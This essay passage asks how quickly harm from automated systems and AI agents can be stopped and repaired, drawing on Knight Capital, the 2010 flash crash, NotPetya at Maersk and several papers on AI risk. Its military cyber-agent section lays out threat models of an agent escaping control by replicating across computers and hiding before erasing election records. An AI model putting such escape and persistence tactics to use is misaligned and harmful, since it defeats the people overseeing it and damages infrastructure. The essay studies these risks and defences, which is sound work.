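Knight had a chance to detect the fault before it lost any money. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked this limit to any system that could block orders. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades behind this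 position were coming from.

Staff then misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. Meanwhile, the router stayed connected to the market because Knight had no procedure for halting it.

In 2012, Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. By comparison, it had lost nearly $7.5 million in total when it accidentally traded on test data in October 2011. Knight could have stopped the 2012 losses before finding the cause by disconnecting the router, which normally handled around 1% of trading in US shares. It already had an automatic cut-off that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when their losses passed a limit.

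Investors rescued Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight therefore never fully recovered, although the market did. Some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones, and other parties gained much of the money Knight lost.

The router was fixed code that repeated one step without supervision and could not change what it did, so it was not an agent in any useful sense. Its owners still took 45 minutes to stop it, even though they could reach every server it ran on and met no resistance. Outsiders trying to stop someone else's agent would probably need longer.

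### A five-second pause

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged in the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within the hour. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows an index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High volume normally means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-speed trading programs passing contracts back and forth among themselves. The selling program was still set to sell more as volume rose.

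By 2:45 the fund manager's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, according to the official findings quoted in Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010). At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised as soon as trading resumed, and then began to rise. The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

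The exchange's pause ended the fall in the contract's price without stopping the program. In the harm model, the pause lowered h and left S unchanged. It also came much faster than the response by Knight's staff, because people had chosen the trigger in advance, so nobody had to diagnose the problem while prices were falling.

Other safeguards made matters worse. Many trading firms had set limits at which their own programs would stop or trade less. Each firm had good reason to do this, but when prices reached these limits, so many firms withdrew at once that few buyers were left for individual shares. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000. According to the official report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 took place at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

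The exchanges later cancelled trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price, and let the others stand. An investor whose shares had sold for half their earlier price therefore had no remedy, even though the main share indices ended the day only about 3% down. The exchanges could cancel trades only because they had a complete record of who had sold what to whom.

The selling program was barely an agent, since it followed one rule with one input. Some of the high-speed programs were closer to being agents, because they reacted to prices to make a profit. But the fall came from how all these programs reacted to each other, so we can learn little from it about how hard a single agent would be to stop.

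### NotPetya and the rebuilding of Maersk

NotPetya was malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped the computers it infected. It hit the Danish shipping group Maersk, among other companies. According to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, Maersk's screens went black on 27 June, and the malware infected more than 60,000 of the company's PCs across more than 120 countries.

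Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, SecurityWeek reports. Deloitte, which helped with the work, says rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Both figures may be right if normal operations resumed after ten days and the remaining work took longer. Snabe thought a job of this size would normally take at least six months, CIO Dive reports. During the recovery, Maersk's employees coordinated its shipping by hand, and volume fell by only 20%.

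The Maersk case supports premise 4 most strongly of the three. Malware disabled nearly all the computers of Maersk, one of the world's largest shipping companies, but its staff kept most of the business going because they understood the work well enough to do it another way. Reinstalling the computers didn't recover the money lost, which Maersk expected to total between $200 million and $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*.

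NotPetya resembles a narrow agent more than Knight's router does, because it found and infected new machines by itself. But it was fixed code and could not adapt to what people did. How long it kept running also made little difference to Maersk, because stopping every remaining copy would not have restored the files Maersk had already lost. The cost depended almost entirely on how quickly Maersk could rebuild its systems.

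Maersk also had help from more than 130 people at Deloitte, and most of the world's companies were still running. It could not have rebuilt in ten days if the malware had disabled its consultants, suppliers and banks at the same time. Its recovery is therefore weak evidence about how companies would recover from an attack that hit thousands of them at once.

### The case for resilience

Whether people could recover from something much larger than NotPetya is disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are fairly optimistic. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. It argues that governments should aim mainly for *resilience*, which means making harm less likely when something unexpected happens and limiting the harm that does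 occur.

The essay lists tools that other branches of engineering already use. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, which raises λ in the harm model. The principle of least privilege limits a program's access to what it needs for its task, which lowers h. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that harm that would have been unrecoverable becomes recoverable.

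The flash crash supports the argument for circuit breakers, at least when an exchange applies them to everyone at once. Knight Capital shows that companies may know about a safeguard and still fail to install it where they need it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But Knight's router had handled orders for years before a botched update made it fail, and a longer record of good performance would not have prevented that.

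They allow for some exceptions. A company might be so big that its failure would harm everyone, for example if its AI agent controlled nearly all consumer devices and wiped their data. They propose preventing any company from gaining that much control. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and would need a separate study.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but was more worried about the risks, and suggested that these could justify extraordinary government controls on what AI companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that such controls would gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones. They argue that the time and money are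 better spent on defences that work wherever an attack comes from.

The reply to Thompson concedes that attackers can use a new technology straight away, while companies usually take years to adapt their work to it. It also concedes that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk, and that governments have so far done little to change this. The reply sounds less confident than Narayanan's earlier slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, in which he summed up the state of preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

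Even the optimists claim only that people who prepare can recover from what an agent does, and they say many have yet to prepare. We can't tell from Maersk's experience whether a small hospital, without spare cash or a large team of consultants, would be working again in ten days.

Biological harm is a harder case for resilience. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor on LessWrong, names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A contagious disease keeps doing harm after people have stopped whatever released it, so λ hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those points, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biological material. That is a reasonable plan for preventing a release, but it doesn't show that people could recover from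 one.

### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025) address part of what Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they discuss AI agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks for a state without human direction. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, but argued that one could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent.

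Security specialists divide a cyberattack into seven steps, from gathering information about a target to doing the damage. AI tools could already perform most of these steps separately, but in 2025 they were weak at deciding what to do at the end and at directing the whole operation. In the attack on Hugging Face a year later, AI agents chose a target and broke in, which makes that weakness look smaller.

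According to this argument, states also have motives to deploy such agents. They already use cyberattacks on power, fuel and water supplies to coerce each other. A small state might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. States that fear falling behind may deploy agents before testing them properly, and then lose control of one.

Dubber and Lazar think replication separates this from an ordinary accident. An armed robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a cyber agent could copy itself to machines around the world, or spread the parts of its neural network over many computers and replace any part that defenders removed. Defenders could never be certain they had found every piece. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread across distant computers would run slowly and might be easier to notice, but they consider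 this an engineering problem that a well-funded state could solve.

They also argue that such an agent would not be too brittle to do harm. Computers communicate in fixed formats with labelled fields, so an agent on a network has much less to interpret than a robot on a battlefield. They put the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya, which could not adapt at all, at more than $14 billion.

This is a good answer to the claim that a cyber agent would fail by itself, but a weaker one to premise 2, which concerns failures that opponents cause on purpose. WannaCry did its damage, but it still stopped spreading when a researcher registered a domain name. Dubber and Lazar evidently think cyber agents would have similar weaknesses, because they recommend research into luring the agents onto isolated decoy machines and feeding them corrupted data.

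In their main example, an agent ordered to disrupt an election breaks into the electoral commission's network, waits for weeks and erases the voter rolls and their backups just before the commission is due to print them. The agent has to stay hidden for a long time, but it does not have to outlast its opponents, because nobody opposes it while it waits and the erasure is quick. If the commission had printed the rolls a week earlier, it could have held the election anyway. Replication would matter more after the attack. Maersk could reconnect its rebuilt computers without expecting NotPetya to adapt and attack them again. The commission could not be so confident if copies of the agent were still at large, and both repair and harm might go on for months.

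The agents in this scenario contain language models that read stolen documents and follow the news to time an attack, so they are not narrow. They know a lot about the world, including something about the people who would try to stop them. The paper is therefore evidence that catastrophe does not require superintelligence. A narrow program could erase the same files, but it would probably need a person to tell it when to do so.

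The two sides also mean different things by catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. It killed well over 200,000 people, a permanent loss for them and their families, but the countries it struck rebuilt. Someone could therefore accept everything Dubber and Lazar say about such agents and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that resilient societies would survive them.

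### Which catastrophes need a lasting agent

Turchin and Denkenberger set a much higher bar. They count only disasters that would cause human extinction or the end of civilisation, and they list several that might come from narrow AI. They don't estimate how likely any of these is. The times in the table are rough judgements based on how each scenario would work:

| Scenario | How long the AI would have to run | After people stop it |
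|---|---|---|
| A faulty warning or planning system starts a nuclear war | Minutes | The war may continue |
| Malware disables power, transport and other infrastructure in many countries | Minutes to days | Outages last until people repair the systems |
| Large swarms of armed drones attack people | Hours to days | The deaths remain, and a war may follow |
| Someone uses AI to help create a dangerous pathogen | Until it has given its help | The disease may keep spreading |
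| Ransomware pays people to improve it and install it on other computers | Months or years | New infections largely end |
| An automated economy gradually pushes people out | Decades | People may find it hard to manage without the system |

Only the ransomware and automated economy scenarios require the agent to persist. In the others, an agent could do most of its harm before people had diagnosed the problem, or the harm would continue after the agent was stopped. Even if Premise 3 is true, it would therefore do little to reduce the harm in those scenarios.

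The ransomware avoids premise 3 in a way that no malware described so far has. It could not repair itself, but it could use the ransom money to pay programmers to repair it, without any single operator in charge. The programmers would supply the world knowledge it lacked. It would need to find willing programmers and a way to pay them that the police could not block, so people would have months to act against it.

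The automated economy, by contrast, would last because many people would profit from it or depend on it and might never agree to oppose it. Until they did, its persistence, as defined here, would not have begun.

Several of the other scenarios use the word "narrow" loosely. The malware that Turchin and Denkenberger imagine can read someone's email, write a convincing message from a colleague and build a simple model of the outside world. They concede that malware affecting only one kind of target would probably not cause extinction. Extinction would require many such programs to strike at about the same time, or one that affected almost every computer and was instructed to do as much damage as possible. If the malware improved gradually, security companies might keep up with it. A surprise attack is the most dangerous because it leaves no time to learn from smaller attacks.

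The nuclear scenario could begin with a computer error, so it requires neither broad knowledge nor a clever attack. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that computer errors have been a main cause of past false alarms. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Nobody had to stop the system, because it could not launch anything without people. If its designers had connected it directly to the Soviet missiles, discovering the fault ten minutes later would have been too late to prevent a launch.

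Turchin and Denkenberger also mention that people could switch off the most vulnerable systems during an attack. This works only if people can manage without those systems for a while. As power, transport and food production come to depend more on computers, switching the computers off could leave people without food, heating or medicine. Dubber and Lazar therefore recommend keeping manual controls and paper copies of critical records. Maersk got through its ten days because its staff could still coordinate ships by hand. A company that had automated that work for a generation might have no staff left who knew how to do it.
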